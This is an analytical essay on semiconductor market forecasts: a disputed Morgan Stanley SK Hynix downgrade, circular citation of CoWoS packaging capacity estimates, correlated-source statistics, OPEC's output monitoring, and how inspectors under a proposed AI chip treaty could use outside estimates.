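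On Sunday 15 September, Morgan Stanley published the report "Winter looms". Its analysts, led by Shawn Kim, cut their price target for SK Hynix from 260,000 to 120,000 won and their recommendation from "overweight" (buy more than the usual share) to "underweight" (hold less). They expected HBM supply to more than double in 2025 as Samsung began supplying Nvidia, and thought oversupply and weaker demand would bring a downturn, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix shares nosedive after Morgan Stanley downgrade* (2024). On 19 September, when the Korean market reopened after a holiday, SK Hynix shares fell by as much as 11% before closing 6.14% lower at 152,800 won.

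That fall implies a closing price of about 162,800 won on the 13th. The shares sold that day were worth about 165 billion won ($123 million), and whoever sold them avoided a loss of about 10 billion won. By 30 September the price had risen to 174,600 won, so anyone who had sold on the 13th and not yet bought the shares back would have done better to keep them.

Korean law bars a firm that publishes research from trading the shares it covers for its own gain from the time the research is final until 24 hours after publication. The Korea Exchange began examining the accounts behind the sale, and South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), asked Morgan Stanley for documents. The FSS would begin a wider investigation if the documents suggested a breach, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times.

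The innocent explanation is that the shares belonged to clients. A broker carries out its clients' orders under its own name, so the daily ranking of sellers shows which broker handled a sale, not who owned the shares. A week later, the exchange was still trying to find out who owned them (윤, 2024, *Korea Exchange looks into Morgan Stanley's sale of SK hynix shares*). Clients also had their own reasons to sell. The shares had fallen from 193,300 won on 1 August to 156,400 on 6 September, according to UBS's price history, and foreign investors had been losing interest as Samsung increased its HBM output. The 13th was the last trading day before a five-day break, and some investors prefer to hold less over a break.

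The size of the sale is the main evidence on the other side. Market insiders told The Korea Times that it was highly unusual for a single broker to sell over a million shares of the company in a day. Even if the bank was filling client orders, that would not completely settle the matter, because a client could have heard from someone at the bank what was coming.

An exchange official called the exchange's inquiry routine, according to Reuters' *Korea Exchange probes SK Hynix sell order at Morgan Stanley's Seoul office*, and a former employee of the regulator said that a Korean broker would have been treated the same way. The FSS declined to comment on the case in October 2024. *摩根史坦利 Sean Kim 頻發半導體預警 南韓股市劇震凸顯產業挑戰* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese review of Kim's record from August 2026, describes the opening of the inquiry but gives no result. Neither authority appears to have announced a finding,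 so there is no public evidence that Morgan Stanley did anything wrong and no public explanation of who sold.

### What HBM did next

Shim and Bae (2024), in *Analysts rebut Morgan Stanley’s chip winter view; oversupply unlikely*, report that other analysts quickly rejected the forecast as exaggerated. Critics also pointed out that Morgan Stanley was recommending Nvidia and TSMC as beneficiaries of spending on AI data centres. If Nvidia was going to sell many more AI chips, it would need much more HBM.

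The French bank BNP Paribas shared Morgan Stanley's concern, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Morgan Stanley and BNP Paribas Agree "Concerns Over HBM 'Oversupply'"*. Experts there thought the memory makers were unlikely to hold back supply while competing over each new generation of HBM, so any oversupply would depend on how much the big technology companies bought.

Those companies bought nearly all of it. The table compares the forecast with later figures from Epoch AI, UBS and the Korean broker SK Securities (SK증권). The SK Securities figures come from its *SK 하이닉스 2Q26 Conference call* (2026).

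| Morgan Stanley's forecast, September 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| HBM supply more than doubles in 2025 | The HBM market grew by 91%, from $18.4 billion to $35.1 billion |
| Oversupply of HBM | By the last quarter of 2025, only about 3% of HBM by value had no identified buyer |
| SK Hynix's operating margin peaks in early 2025 | 41% in the second quarter of 2025, 76% in the second quarter of 2026 |
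| A downturn in memory later in 2025 | SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by 24% in the last quarter of 2025 |
| SK Hynix shares worth 120,000 won | The lowest price UBS lists after the report is 161,100 won, in November 2024 |

The report was roughly right about supply, allowing for market figures that are in dollars and partly reflect price, but it was wrong about demand. Judged on its supply figures alone, it would have rated highly, but an investor who followed its advice would have missed an enormous rise. SK Hynix's DRAM prices went on rising, by 64% in the first quarter of 2026 and 29% in the second, which took them to about 2.8 times their level at the end of 2024.

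Morgan Stanley admitted part of the error within six weeks, after SK Hynix reported record profits. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Analysts Say They Were Wrong on SK Hynix Target* (2024) quotes the analysts as saying they were wrong "in the near term – but not the memory cycle peak". They raised their price target by 8% to 130,000 won, still the lowest of any firm covering the company, and kept the underweight rating. In an unofficial copy of a 2026 Morgan Stanley note, Kim instead rates the shares overweight and argues that the price undervalues sustainable growth in AI demand.

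The sequence suggests that the analysts made a mistaken forecast and were slow to drop it. It doesn't particularly support the idea that Morgan Stanley wrote the report to profit from a falling price. BNP Paribas had the same worry, and Morgan Stanley kept its pessimistic rating after the price had recovered, when a quick trade would already have been over.

### Whether anyone punishes a bad forecast

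Brokers can reply that clients who lose money on bad research will take their business elsewhere. This pressure works best where companies publish results. SK Hynix reports its profits every quarter, so Morgan Stanley had to answer for its forecast almost immediately. CoWoS forecasts can't be checked this way, so an analyst whose figure was 20% too high can revise it without admitting a mistake.

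Clients may also care whether other people will believe a forecast. Someone who sold SK Hynix shares as soon as the market reopened on 19 September, and bought them back near that day's low, could have made money from a forecast that was wrong.

Kim remained influential after the error. He had warned of a glut of flash memory in 2017, and his August 2021 report "Memory, Winter is Coming" came shortly before a two-year slump, so clients had other forecasts to judge him by. In July 2026 his team told clients at private briefings in Hong Kong and Singapore that stocks of flash memory had reached 13 weeks' supply and that the DRAM cycle would peak in the last quarter of the year. SK Hynix shares then fell 14.65% in a day and Samsung shares fell 13.39%, according to 吳, who attributes the falls to the briefings. Others doubted that Kim was the cause. Clients at the briefings heard the forecast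 before the public did, and brokers normally sell this kind of early access.

Joseph Moore, who covers American chip companies for Morgan Stanley, disagreed with his colleague Kim and expected DRAM shortages to last perhaps until 2028. The two men presumably had the same conflicts of interest, so their sources explain the gap between their forecasts better than their employer does. Moore looked mainly at the spending plans of American cloud companies, while Kim looked mainly at distributors and module makers in Asia, where he expected a slowdown to appear first.

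Companies can also punish the analysts who cover them. In July 2026 SK Hynix raised about $26.5 billion by listing shares in the United States and chose Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan to lead the sale. Morgan Stanley was the only top-tier bank it left out, according to *被SK海力士踢出局，“韩国芯片唱空专业户”大摩在韩快混不下去了* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), which describes the bank in its headline as a habitual bear on Korean chips. At a commission of 0.5% the four banks would share about $130 million, so an equal share among five would have earned Morgan Stanley about $26 million.

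Unnamed bankers, including former Morgan Stanley executives, told the Korean press that staff in Seoul wondered whether Kim's reports had lost them the deal and thought they should be more careful in future. SK Hynix may have had other reasons for its choice, and Kim had been recommending the shares earlier that year. But even if the staff were mistaken, an analyst who believes that a warning of oversupply could cost the bank $26 million has a reason to soften it, while a forecast of shortage puts no comparable fee at risk.

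SK Hynix also had an interest in the argument. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, and the chairman of its parent group, Chey Tae-won, dismissed the idea of an HBM glut because customers fix volumes and prices one to two years ahead. Such contracts make a sudden collapse less likely, but they also delay signs of a glut in the order book, since a buyer that has ordered too much for 2027 may not cut back until it negotiates for 2028.

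## How one estimate comes to look like several

Newsletters, forums and trade sites copy one another's CoWoS numbers and often drop the name of whoever made the estimate. A reader who distrusts one broker's forecast and checks it against others may therefore find several websites that agree only because they repeat the same analyst's figure.

### Tracing Epoch AI's packaging figures

Epoch AI uses outside figures for CoWoS supply in its model of chip components, and it names its sources more carefully than most. It gives a range for the end of each year from 2023 to 2026, crediting SemiWiki alone for 2023 and 2024, SemiWiki and TrendForce for 2025, and SemiWiki and DigiTimes for 2026. SemiWiki's figures therefore appear to be confirmed by two other publishers.

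The SemiWiki source is almost certainly *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a forum post by Daniel Nenni, one of the site's administrators. The name of an image file in the post, read as a computer timestamp, gives 31 December 2024. Nenni seems to have copied the text from a newsletter called SEMI Vision, because it ends by thanking SEMI Vision's readers and asking them to subscribe.

The post puts total CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers per month for 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for 2026. Epoch gives the same four ranges and also cites TrendForce and DigiTimes. Those two sources did not change the ranges, so at most they agree with the post's figures. One of DigiTimes's forecasts for the end of 2026, published in 2025, was 88,000, just below the post's range.

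SEMI Vision's text closely resembles a Commercial Times report that TrendForce's news desk summarised on 13 December 2024. Both report that TSMC's AP6B plant in Zhunan received its occupancy permit on 3 December, and that TSMC had begun the Chiayi plant in May and its steel frame was already going up. Both also report that the AP5B plant in Taichung was expected to open in the first half of 2025, and that AP8, the former Innolux factory in Tainan, was expected to start small-scale production at the end of that year.

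Two reporters could have collected those facts separately, but they are less likely to have independently estimated that AP8 had floor space for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, reasoned from this that TSMC would not give the whole plant to CoWoS, and listed the same three other technologies in the same order. One item in the newsletter's list also looks garbled. TrendForce's summary has CPO, or co-packaged optics, which puts optical connections in the same package as the chip. The newsletter has "CP" and spells it out as "Chip-on-Photonic Packaging", which looks like a guess at an abbreviation that had lost its last letter.

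The capacity figures in the newsletter and Commercial Times overlap but are not identical. Commercial Times, citing institutional investors, gave 35,000 wafers a month for 2024, 70,000 for 2025 and 90,000 for 2026. Its 2024 and 2026 figures match the bottom of the newsletter's ranges, and its 2025 figure matches the middle. The newsletter also has a figure for 2023 and a breakdown of demand by customer, neither of which appears in TrendForce's summary of the Commercial Times report. The summary does include CoWoS's share of TSMC's revenue, which the newsletter omits. Some of the newsletter's numbers had been circulating for months. In 2024 the Taiwanese financial news site Anue reported about 15,000 wafers a month for 2023 and 40,000 for the end of 2024, crediting only "the industry".

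A common origin is therefore likely but not proven. It is also unclear which publication drew on the other, if either did. SEMI Vision must have written its text after 3 December, but possibly before Commercial Times printed its report, or both may have used an earlier article. The obvious test would be to compare the newsletter with the newspaper's Chinese text, since TrendForce's summary may have left out the details that would settle the question.

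Commercial Times itself seems to have combined figures from different places. It expected CoWoS capacity to grow by 50% a year from 2022 to 2026. If capacity reached 90,000 at the end of that period, it must have started at

90,000 ÷ 1.5⁴ ≈ 17,800 wafers per month

in 2022, which is more than the newsletter's range for a year later. The growth rate probably came from TSMC, which had forecast "over 50%" for the same period in September 2024, according to TrendForce. The word "over" had disappeared by December, and the investors' 90,000 presumably came from somewhere else.

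### Three days in January

On 3 January 2025, three days after the apparent date of Nenni's post, SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) repeated the newsletter's ranges for 2025 and 2026 and its customer shares, crediting them to "industry insights". Nenni's post lists one customer as "AWS + Alchip", meaning Amazon's cloud business and a Taiwanese firm that helps design chips. SemiMedia lists AWS "and AI chipmakers", probably a misreading of "Alchip".

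Mistakes like this help in tracing a figure. Two analysts may both arrive at 70,000 because it is right, but they are unlikely to invent the same wrong name independently. Editors of old manuscripts have long used shared errors to work out which copy descends from which.

| Published | Where | Capacity at the end of 2025 (wafers per month) | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | TrendForce's news desk | 70,000 | Institutional investors, in Commercial Times |
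| About 31 December 2024 | Nenni | 65,000–75,000 | Nobody (text from SEMI Vision) |
| 2 January 2025 | TrendForce's news desk | 75,000 | Industry sources, in Economic Daily News |
| 3 January 2025 | SemiMedia | 65,000–75,000 | "Industry insights" |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 65,000–75,000 | SemiWiki, TrendForce |

The table's five entries come from at most three origins: the investors who spoke to Commercial Times, the sources who spoke to Economic Daily News, and whatever work SEMI Vision did on its own. There may be fewer, since the same analyst can talk to two newspapers in a month.

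SemiMedia's January article contains a second forecast, of 75,000 to 80,000, which it credits to a separate TrendForce report. In February SemiMedia printed the same range but attributed it to industry sources. The February figure is probably the January forecast with TrendForce's name removed, though it looks like a new forecast in a list ordered by date.

Brokers' estimates get repeated in this way too. Yang's DigiTimes story on each customer's share of TSMC's packaging in 2027 took Morgan Stanley's forecast from another outlet's report. Someone searching for those shares could find them under three names, although only Morgan Stanley had estimated them.

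### What "TrendForce says" can mean

TrendForce publishes its researchers' forecasts and its news desk's summaries of other people's forecasts under the same name. TrendForce News "operates independently from our research team", according to the notice above its articles, and most of its CoWoS items relay reports from Taiwanese newspapers. TrendForce labels these articles "[News]" at the start of the headline and names the source outlets at the end.

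Those labels tend to disappear when another outlet picks up the story. In October 2024 the news desk relayed a MoneyDJ report about TSMC's expansion, together with remarks from TSMC's earnings call. The hardware site TechPowerUp ran the item under a headline crediting TrendForce. Readers of the headline would have credited TrendForce's analysts with a forecast that came from MoneyDJ's sources.

Epoch's citation of "TrendForce" for the end of 2025 has the same problem. The TrendForce research team's April 2024 forecast, just under 80,000, is above Epoch's range. Two figures from TrendForce's news desk fall within it. One is 70,000, from Commercial Times, and the other is 75,000, which *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) took from Economic Daily News. If Epoch meant the Commercial Times figure, its second source for 2025 was the same report that its first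 source resembles.

Sometimes one article contains both kinds of figure. TrendForce's June 2026 item gives Economic Daily News's capacity estimate, then TrendForce's own expectation that the worst of the packaging shortage will begin to ease by 2027. It also cites Reuters for TSMC's growth rate, Commercial Times for news of TSMC's panel packaging, and TrendForce's own newsletter for a forecast about Nvidia's Feynman chips. A citation of "TrendForce, June 2026" could refer to any of these. Because the investors cited by the newspaper and TrendForce's researchers both expected the shortage to ease, the article can also read as though TrendForce had checked the newspaper's numbers, though nothing in it suggests that the research team did.

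### Which of Epoch's checks are independent

Epoch compares its results with outside estimates, some of which trace back to the same forum post. It estimates AMD's share of CoWoS in 2025 at 8.6% and Google's at about 13%, and notes that SemiWiki's figures are 8% and 13%.

To calculate a share, Epoch divides a company's wafers by total supply, and the supply comes from the post's ranges. Their midpoints are 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, so an even rise gives

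(37,500 + 70,000) ÷ 2 × 12 = 645,000 wafers

for the year, almost exactly the total that Epoch's shares imply. If the true supply was 10% higher, AMD's share would be 7.8% instead of 8.6%. Both round to within a point of the post's 8%, so the comparison could not have shown that the ranges were wrong.

The post's 13% is Broadcom's share, which may include chips for customers other than Google. The post lists 1% separately for Xilinx, a chip designer that AMD bought in 2022, so AMD's full share would be 9%. These differences are small and matter mainly because the post forecast demand for a year that had not begun, whereas Epoch looked back on it. The post forecast 63% for Nvidia, compared with Epoch's 58.5%, a gap of about 29,000 wafers.

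Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's wafers is much better supported, because it starts from Nvidia's revenue and needs no figure for TSMC's capacity. For 2024 it came within 3% of JPMorgan's estimate, and an error in a newsletter's capacity ranges could not have produced that agreement. JPMorgan may also have started from Nvidia's accounts, but an audited revenue figure is much less likely to be wrong than a rumour.

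The comparison for memory is also fairly independent, because Epoch AI built its market total from sources other than TrendForce. TrendForce estimates that Nvidia accounted for 68% of the HBM used in 2025, by value, AMD for 10%, Google for 9% and Amazon for 8%. Epoch's estimates are 69%, 7%, 8% and 6%. Both may still have learned about Nvidia's purchases from the same memory makers.

The newsletter's ranges proved reasonably accurate despite their obscure origin. Equipment makers later put capacity at the end of 2025 at 70,000, exactly in the middle of the newsletter's range. The range for 2026 now looks too low, since the press expects about 130,000. Someone replying to Nenni had already written that the numbers were "not far-reaching" and that TSMC would probably exceed them. The low 2026 range has little effect on Epoch's results, which stop at the end of 2025.

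### How much five estimates are worth

Statisticians have a way to count sources that partly repeat one another. Suppose several analysts estimate the same capacity, and each is typically wrong by 20%. Part of each analyst's error is their own, such as a mistaken guess about how fast a machine runs. The rest is shared, perhaps because they asked the same toolmaker or because TSMC later changed its plans. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how much of the error they share. It is 0 if their errors have nothing in common and 1 if they all make the same error.

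Averaging cancels out private errors but leaves the shared one untouched. If n estimates have equal typical errors and every pair has the same correlation, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

fully independent estimates. This is the effective number of sources. For five estimates and a ρ of 0.7, it is

5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 5 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 1.3.

The typical error of the average is 20% divided by the square root of the effective number of estimates, or about 17%. If the five estimates were independent, it would be 20% divided by the square root of five, or about 9%.

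| ρ | Effective number of sources, out of five | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 13.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 15.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 17.4% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 19.2% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 20.0% |

Adding more estimates of the same kind hardly helps. With a ρ of 0.7, twenty estimates are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and no number of them can be equivalent to more than 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. Someone who already has five would learn more from one estimate made in a different way, such as from chip sales, than from fifteen more based on calls to toolmakers.

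Correlated estimates also look more accurate than they are. When analysts share most of their error, their figures lie close together, because only the errors they don't share make the figures differ. With a typical error of 20% and a ρ of 0.7, the figures would scatter by only about 11% (20% times the square root of 0.3). A reader who took that scatter for the analysts' typical error, and assumed their errors were independent, would expect the average of five estimates to have a typical error of about 5%. It would actually be 17%, more than three times as large.

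The same problem can affect a careful model. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in its results by drawing each uncertain input, including the capacity benchmarks, separately from its range. But SEMI Vision supplied the ranges for both the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so if it had counted some outside packagers' capacity as TSMC's, for example, both would be too high. Treating the two half-ranges, 2,500 and 5,000 wafers a month, as typical errors gives an uncertainty in 2025's average capacity of about 2,800 wafers a month if the errors are independent and 3,750, a third more, if they are fully correlated.

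The formula assumes that every pair of estimates is equally correlated, which is rarely true of press figures. A copy has a ρ of exactly 1 with its original, so it makes sense to remove copies before applying the formula. If five published numbers are three copies of one estimate and two of another, only two estimates remain. With a ρ of 0.7 between them, they count as 2 ÷ 1.7, or about 1.2 independent sources.

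### Where the correlation could come from

The 0.7 is an assumption chosen to show the effect. To measure ρ, a researcher would need several analysts' forecasts of the same quantities and the true values. The researcher could then calculate how closely the analysts' errors rise and fall together from one date to the next.

The published forecasts allow a very rough estimate of how closely two publishers' errors are related. DigiTimes and TrendForce both forecast TSMC's CoWoS capacity for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Compared with the later estimates of 16,000, 37,500 and 70,000, DigiTimes was off by −31%, −47% and −14%, and TrendForce by −25%, −57% and +14%. The average product of the paired errors divided by the average squared error is about 0.88, or about 0.6 without the end of 2024. Three dates are far too few to tell whether 0.7 is right, and the later estimates used as true values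 also come from the press. Still, the calculation gives no reason to think the two publishers' errors were independent.

ρ could be high even if nobody had copied. In June 2023 neither DigiTimes nor TrendForce could have known how many machines TSMC would order that October, so two analysts with completely separate contacts would both have missed it. Such shared errors are hard to avoid in forecasts but should mostly disappear from estimates of existing capacity. If the errors in those estimates were still highly correlated, shared informants or copying would be the more likely cause.

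TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so ρ cannot be measured properly for CoWoS. The closest substitute would be ρ for forecasts of a figure that companies do report, such as TSMC's total wafer shipments or SK Hynix's quarterly profit. A researcher with access to the brokers' old notes could calculate this and use it as a starting point. The value for CoWoS may well be higher, because analysts have no published results to help them correct their methods.

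### Circular reporting

Intelligence analysts call this problem circular reporting. It occurs when a single piece of information reaches an analyst through several channels and so appears to be independently confirmed. A well-documented case is the claim, made before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger.

Between October 2001 and March 2002, Italy's intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of papers that seemed to document the deal. The next month a French official told the State Department that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger, so a second government seemed to support the claim. But according to the US Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report on pre-war intelligence, American officials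 learned on 4 March 2003 that the French had based their assessment on the same papers. Three days later the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the papers were not authentic. The CIA later concluded that the Italian reports were based on the forgeries too.

Britain had made a similar claim, but its origin is less clear. Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence, also from 2004, found that the government had other sources and had not seen the forged papers when it made its assessment. The review called the claim well-founded, though critics have disputed that. So the three governments' apparent agreement may have had two separate origins, or only one.

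The French connection took months to discover partly because intelligence services hide their sources even from allies. Capacity figures are easier to trace, at least for the first step or two. TrendForce's news desk names the newspaper, and the newspaper describes the kind of person it spoke to. The source usually becomes untraceable later, when a newsletter or trade site reprints the number and credits "industry insights". This can mislead readers without any forgery, even if the number is good.

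A capacity figure can also return to its source. If a reporter prints a toolmaker's forecast and a broker uses the story in a model, the toolmaker's managers may take the broker's note as support for their own view, and they will confirm the number when the broker calls to check it.

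## What inspectors could and could not use the estimates for

Any agreement to limit AI development would probably have to cover chip factories, because training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition whose technical body monitors every step of AI chip production, from making the logic dies and HBM to packaging, testing and assembly. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The two governments could also cap annual AI chip production, so that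 no country could build up spare capacity, leave the agreement and race ahead.

Scher and colleagues write much less about outside data. They leave the methods for monitoring plants to a future annex. Their plan for finding existing chips includes supply-chain tracking, open-source intelligence (information that anyone can obtain), power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which a government can request when it suspects a breach.

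Inspectors with permanent access to a plant would have little need for newspaper estimates. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years and weigh the vehicles that came out. Outside estimates would matter more before such access began, when the parties had to agree how much capacity each had, and in the search for undeclared plants.

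### How OPEC checks what its members declare

Oil producers already compare declarations with outside estimates. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and a group of allies led by Russia, together known as OPEC+, agree on limits to how much oil their members pump. Every month OPEC publishes two output figures for each of its members. One comes from the member's government, and the other is the average of estimates by a panel of consultancies, data firms and trade publishers, which OPEC calls "secondary sources". OPEC+ uses the panel's estimates to judge whether members have kept to their limits, and a member that has pumped too much is supposed to make extra cuts later.

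Mollet and Al Muhanna (2018) asked the panel's six members how they made their estimates. Their study, *OPEC Oil Production Data*, comes from a research centre in Saudi Arabia, OPEC's largest producer. All six members started with a country's exports, added the oil it used at home and adjusted for changes in stocks where they could. They relied on much the same informants: port agents, tanker trackers, oil ministries and national oil companies. Many also consulted one another before publishing, and Mollet and Al Muhanna compare the result to an "echo chamber". Even so, their estimates of OPEC's total output in 2016 differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day, between 4% and 5% of the total.

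OPEC (2026) gives both sets of figures for 2025, in thousands of barrels a day:

| Country | Declared | Panel's average | Panel compared with declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 9,480 | 9,471 | −0.1% |
| Iraq | 3,775 | 4,011 | +6.3% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,119 | 3,142 | +0.7% |
| Nigeria | 1,453 | 1,510 | +3.9% |
| Libya | 1,372 | 1,296 | −5.5% |
| Venezuela | 1,081 | 937 | −13.3% |
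| Iran | None | 3,263 | |

According to Mollet and Al Muhanna, a country that is pumping more than its limit has a reason to declare too little, while one that wants a higher limit has a reason to declare too much. Iraq's figures fit the first motive. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, as OPEC+ raised its limits, Iraq's declared output rose by 415,000 barrels a day, but the panel's estimate rose by only 137,000. If the panel was right, Iraq had already been pumping about two-thirds of the declared increase. Venezuela's figures fit the second motive, but the country also blends imported naphtha into its heaviest crude, so part of the gap between its declared output and the panel's estimate may come from what each side counts as crude.

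### Disputes over the panel

The states choose the panel that judges them. In 2018 it consisted of the trade publishers Platts, Argus and Energy Intelligence, the consultancy IHS Markit, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-consuming governments. OPEC+ dropped the IEA in 2022. The IEA responded by making its monthly update on OPEC+ output free to the public, according to its *Statement about Oil Market Report data*.

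In February 2025 ministers removed the EIA and the consultancy Rystad Energy and added three data firms, Kpler, OilX and ESAI. The oil newsletter MEES reports that the decision was unanimous. President Trump had recently called on OPEC to release more oil (Cyprus Mail, *OPEC rolls over oil policy, ditches US government data*, 2025). But an OPEC+ source denied that politics was the reason and said the EIA had not been providing the required information (MEED, *Opec decides to adhere to oil production policy*, 2025). The other five members are Argus, Platts, IHS Markit, Energy Intelligence and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie (Argus Media, *Opec JMMC sees no need to expedite return of output*). S&P Global owns both Platts and IHS Markit, so the eight members have at most seven owners.

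Estimates for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) show how much the choice of panel can matter. In October 2024 the UAE declared production of 2.914 million barrels a day against a limit of 2.912 million, according to S&P Global (2024). The panel's average was 2.955 million, but the IEA estimated 3.23 million and the bank JPMorgan 3.525 million. Adding the IEA's figure to the seven on the panel at the time would have raised the average to about 2.989 million and the UAE's excess from 43,000 to 77,000 barrels a day.

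Emirati officials privately disputed the higher figures, saying they might include condensate, a very light oil that producers blend into their crude but that does not count towards the limits. By then, OPEC+ had made Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia publish plans to make up for their excess production, but not the UAE. Sources in the alliance told S&P Global that politics and market clout had sometimes decided which countries came under scrutiny.

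The UAE announced that it would leave OPEC from May 2026, which removed any reason to hide its output from the group. Yet the IEA's figure for June was about 300,000 barrels a day higher than the 3.8 million the UAE declared, according to Rigzone's *UAE Tells OPEC Its Oil Production Surged Last Month*. The gap had been about the same in October 2024, so at least part of it probably came from differences in method or definition. One month is weak evidence, though, especially one when the UAE was moving oil covertly through a war zone.

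Measuring capacity has caused more trouble than measuring output. ADNOC, the UAE's state oil company, put its capacity at 4.5 million barrels a day, while the EIA estimated 4.0 million and others 4.3 to 4.4 million. According to EnterpriseAM, OPEC+ wants agreed capacity figures because it plans to limit every member's output to the same percentage of its capacity. Its first attempt to agree on them included assessments by consultancies, and Argus Media reports that disagreements over the process delayed the new baselines from 2025 to 2027.

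In November 2025, OPEC+ ministers approved a yearly capacity audit by an outside firm, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). The group chose DeGolyer and MacNaughton, of Dallas, to assess 19 of its 22 members. Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under American sanctions, objected to an American firm, according to Business Recorder's *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan*.

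Some members contested their figures, and Iraq had reportedly rejected its own as too low (Hürriyet Daily News, *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*). Iraq then held up the assessment at the meeting on 29 November 2026 (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*). Johnston (2026), in *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, mentions renewed threats that Iraq might leave the group. OPEC+ put off its decision on future limits until June 2027 (Waters, *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*).

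Iraq thus declares less output than outsiders estimate but claims more capacity. Chipmakers and their governments would have similar incentives, depending on the rules. Governments would gain by overstating their capacity beforehand if an AI agreement let each country make chips in proportion to its existing capacity, and by understating it if the agreement capped capacity.

### What a discrepancy is worth

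Suppose a chipmaker declares a packaging capacity of 100,000 wafers per month (wpm), but an outside analyst estimates 130,000. Such estimates are typically wrong by 20,000 in either direction. Before seeing the estimate, the inspectors thought there was a 5% chance that the company was hiding 30,000 wpm.

If the company is hiding that much, the analyst is exactly right. If the company is honest, the analyst is 30,000 too high, which is 1.5 times the typical error. On the usual bell curve, an estimate of 130,000 is

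e^(1.5² ÷ 2) ≈ 3.1

times as likely if the company is hiding the capacity as if it is honest. The odds of a hidden 30,000 were 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 3.1 gives 0.16, which is a probability of about 14%.

If five analysts all estimated 130,000 and their errors were independent, the inspectors could multiply the odds by 3.1 five times, raising the probability to 94%. But if the analysts share most of their sources, with the correlation of 0.7 assumed earlier, the five estimates count as only about 1.3 independent ones, and the probability is 19%.

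| Evidence | The odds multiply by | Chance of a hidden 30,000 wpm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| One estimate | 3.1 | 14% |
| Five estimates that share sources | 4.4 | 19% |
| The same five, plus one made in an unrelated way | 13.5 | 42% |
| Five estimates wrongly treated as independent | 277 | 94% |

The jump from 19% to 94% comes entirely from an assumption about the analysts. The unrelated estimate in the table is also 130,000 and is as accurate as the others.

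Even five independent estimates would not justify 94% if the analysts might all be counting capacity that the declaration leaves out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their figures include 30,000 wpm at outside packagers, which the chipmaker was not supposed to declare. Five independent analysts are very unlikely to make the same random error, so their agreement has two main explanations. Either the company is hiding capacity and the analysts count the same things as the declaration (5% × 90% = 4.5%), or the company is honest and the analysts' figures include the packagers (95% × 10% = 9.5%). The chance that the company is hiding 30,000 wpm is then just under a third. The dispute over Emirati condensate was also about definitions, and more estimates with the same definition could not have settled it.

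### Where the estimates would help

A 19% chance of a breach is far too low to justify an accusation, but it is a good reason to ask questions. The evidence behind an estimate would be more useful to inspectors than the number. If analysts had counted bonding machines, inspectors could ask for the delivery records and check the machines on the factory floor, including any that the company had moved to another kind of packaging.

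Estimates could also help inspectors decide where to go. The Taiwanese papers have reported the locations, opening dates and floor space of TSMC's packaging plants, and Nikkei named two little-known Chinese sites working on advanced chips. If a declaration omitted a building the press had described, one visit could show whether it contained packaging machines.

Inspectors could also use the estimates to check trends, because a constant percentage error does not affect a growth rate. Suppose a company's declared capacity rises from 60,000 to 100,000 wpm in a year, while outside estimates rise from 78,000 to 130,000. Both have grown by two-thirds, so a consistent difference in what they count could explain the whole gap. If the declaration stayed at 100,000 while the estimates rose from 100,000 to 130,000, inspectors would have good reason to ask what equipment the company had bought that year.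 They should use estimates of existing capacity for this, not forecasts.

Inspectors could also check the declarations for logic, memory and packaging against one another. At 16 chips per wafer, a hidden packaging line of 30,000 wpm could package 480,000 chips a month. If each chip used eight stacks of HBM, the line would need about 3.8 million stacks a month, or 11.5 million a quarter. At 24 gigabytes per stack and $10 per gigabyte, that memory would be worth about $2.8 billion a quarter. Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 left only about $340 million of HBM without an identified buyer. A hidden line of that size, running at full speed, would have been very hard to fit into those figures unless its memory was also missing from the suppliers' accounts.

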